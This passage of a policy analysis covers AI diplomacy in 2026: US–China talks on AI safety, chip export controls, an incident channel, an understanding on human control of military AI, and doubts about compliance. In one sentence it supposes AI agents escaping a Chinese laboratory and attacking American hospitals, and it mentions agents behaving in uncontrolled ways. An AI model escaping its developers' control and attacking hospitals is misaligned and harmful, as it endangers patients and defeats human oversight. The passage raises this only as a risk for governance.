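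The Trump administration does let China buy some advanced chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. He says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. If so, Washington gains little bargaining power by offering these chips.

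China supports wider access for developing countries and objects to American limits. Many of its officials suspect that any exchange would keep China behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". A bargain that Beijing would accept might have to relax the chip controls, which Washington has just tightened.

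The European Union has more to gain from an exchange, since it wants reliable access to frontier models. It also has something to offer, as its AI law already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. ASML's machines also give Europe influence over the chip supply, though the United States has often pressed the Dutch government over who may buy them.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, from the United States in December 2026. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what the pact would contain. Burnham is expected to begin with private talks and would need both Washington and Beijing to agree.

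India would probably demand a lot in return for restraint. It would object to a regime that barred it forever from frontier AI, for the same reason it objects to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Certification might suit India better, because it could keep its right to develop AI by regulating its developers. At its February summit, India asked for shared computing power and data, so cheaper subscriptions alone are unlikely to satisfy it.

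### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The dialogue's main results by early December 2026 were agreements to keep talking and to create an incident channel, and an oral understanding about military AI.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi Jinping agree to begin a dialogue between their governments on AI |
| September 2026, Washington | They establish the dialogue, plan a session for November and agree to create a channel for AI incidents |
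| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, they agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Alarm about Mythos helped revive the talks. Former US officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that discussing safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This is a good reason for Washington to talk, but it may make Chinese officials reluctant to say much.

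The incident channel could help if, for example, AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American hospitals. Officials could warn each other before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war. But Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House document does not explain how the channel will work, who will run it, or which incidents should trigger it.

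The understanding on military AI goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though it is unclear how far. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any" military decision, but he also referred only to "major" military operations. Neither government put the understanding in a written statement, according to VOA. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

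The Shenzhen meeting was three days after the US published its rule on remote access to chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but news reports describe no major breakthrough and no separate session of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

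Washington says one aim of the dialogue is to keep AI from non-state actors. In May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Before the September summit, he said they had discussed cyberattacks by such groups and AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways.

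Beijing has been less specific. Its foreign ministry confirmed in May that there would be a dialogue but did not mention that aim. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September announcements from both governments, which refer only to risks, benefits and incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent himself listed other goals before Shenzhen, including preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. The two governments share an interest in denying models to gangs and have apparently discussed it, but they have not publicly committed to it together. Such a commitment would be awkward for China while its companies publish strong models that any gang can download.

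### Would China comply?

Many American critics of an agreement say that China would sign it, slow its rivals down and carry on in secret. They can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme and to the smuggling of Nvidia chips past US export controls. The smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks, because China never agreed to those controls. China's nuclear record is mixed. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years and helped Pakistan build a bomb, but it joined the treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It later sold Pakistan more reactors, despite other members' doubts that the group's rules allowed it. Joining the treaty was also fairly easy for China, because it could keep its own weapons.

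One reply is that an agreement does not have to depend on trust. Stafford and Trager argue that a little cheating may not matter much to the leader, and that others would probably notice the hiring and purchases that large-scale cheating would require. This is fairly persuasive for a project that needs 100,000 chips and its own power station. But the argument weakens each year as the same capability needs fewer chips, and a government might pull ahead with a project small enough to hide.

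Chinese officials have reasons to doubt American compliance too. The United States has left several arms control treaties, and in 2026 it first loosened and then tightened its chip controls. Both governments might therefore prefer to make small exchanges first, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Safety methods are a natural place to start. Rendall and colleagues argue that sharing them would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race, and they cite the American decision to share technology with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state would have good reason to adopt a method that makes AI reliably do what its developers intend, whoever discovered it. But such methods may also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up.

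Other states could make a bargain without China, but it would be worth less. If Washington offers Brazil a vetted flaw-finding service in return for not developing or publishing such models, Brazil will compare the offer with a Chinese open-weight model that is perhaps nine months older and comes with no conditions. Many hospitals would find the older model good enough. China's cooperation may therefore matter at least as much for limiting what its companies release freely as for limiting what its laboratories build.
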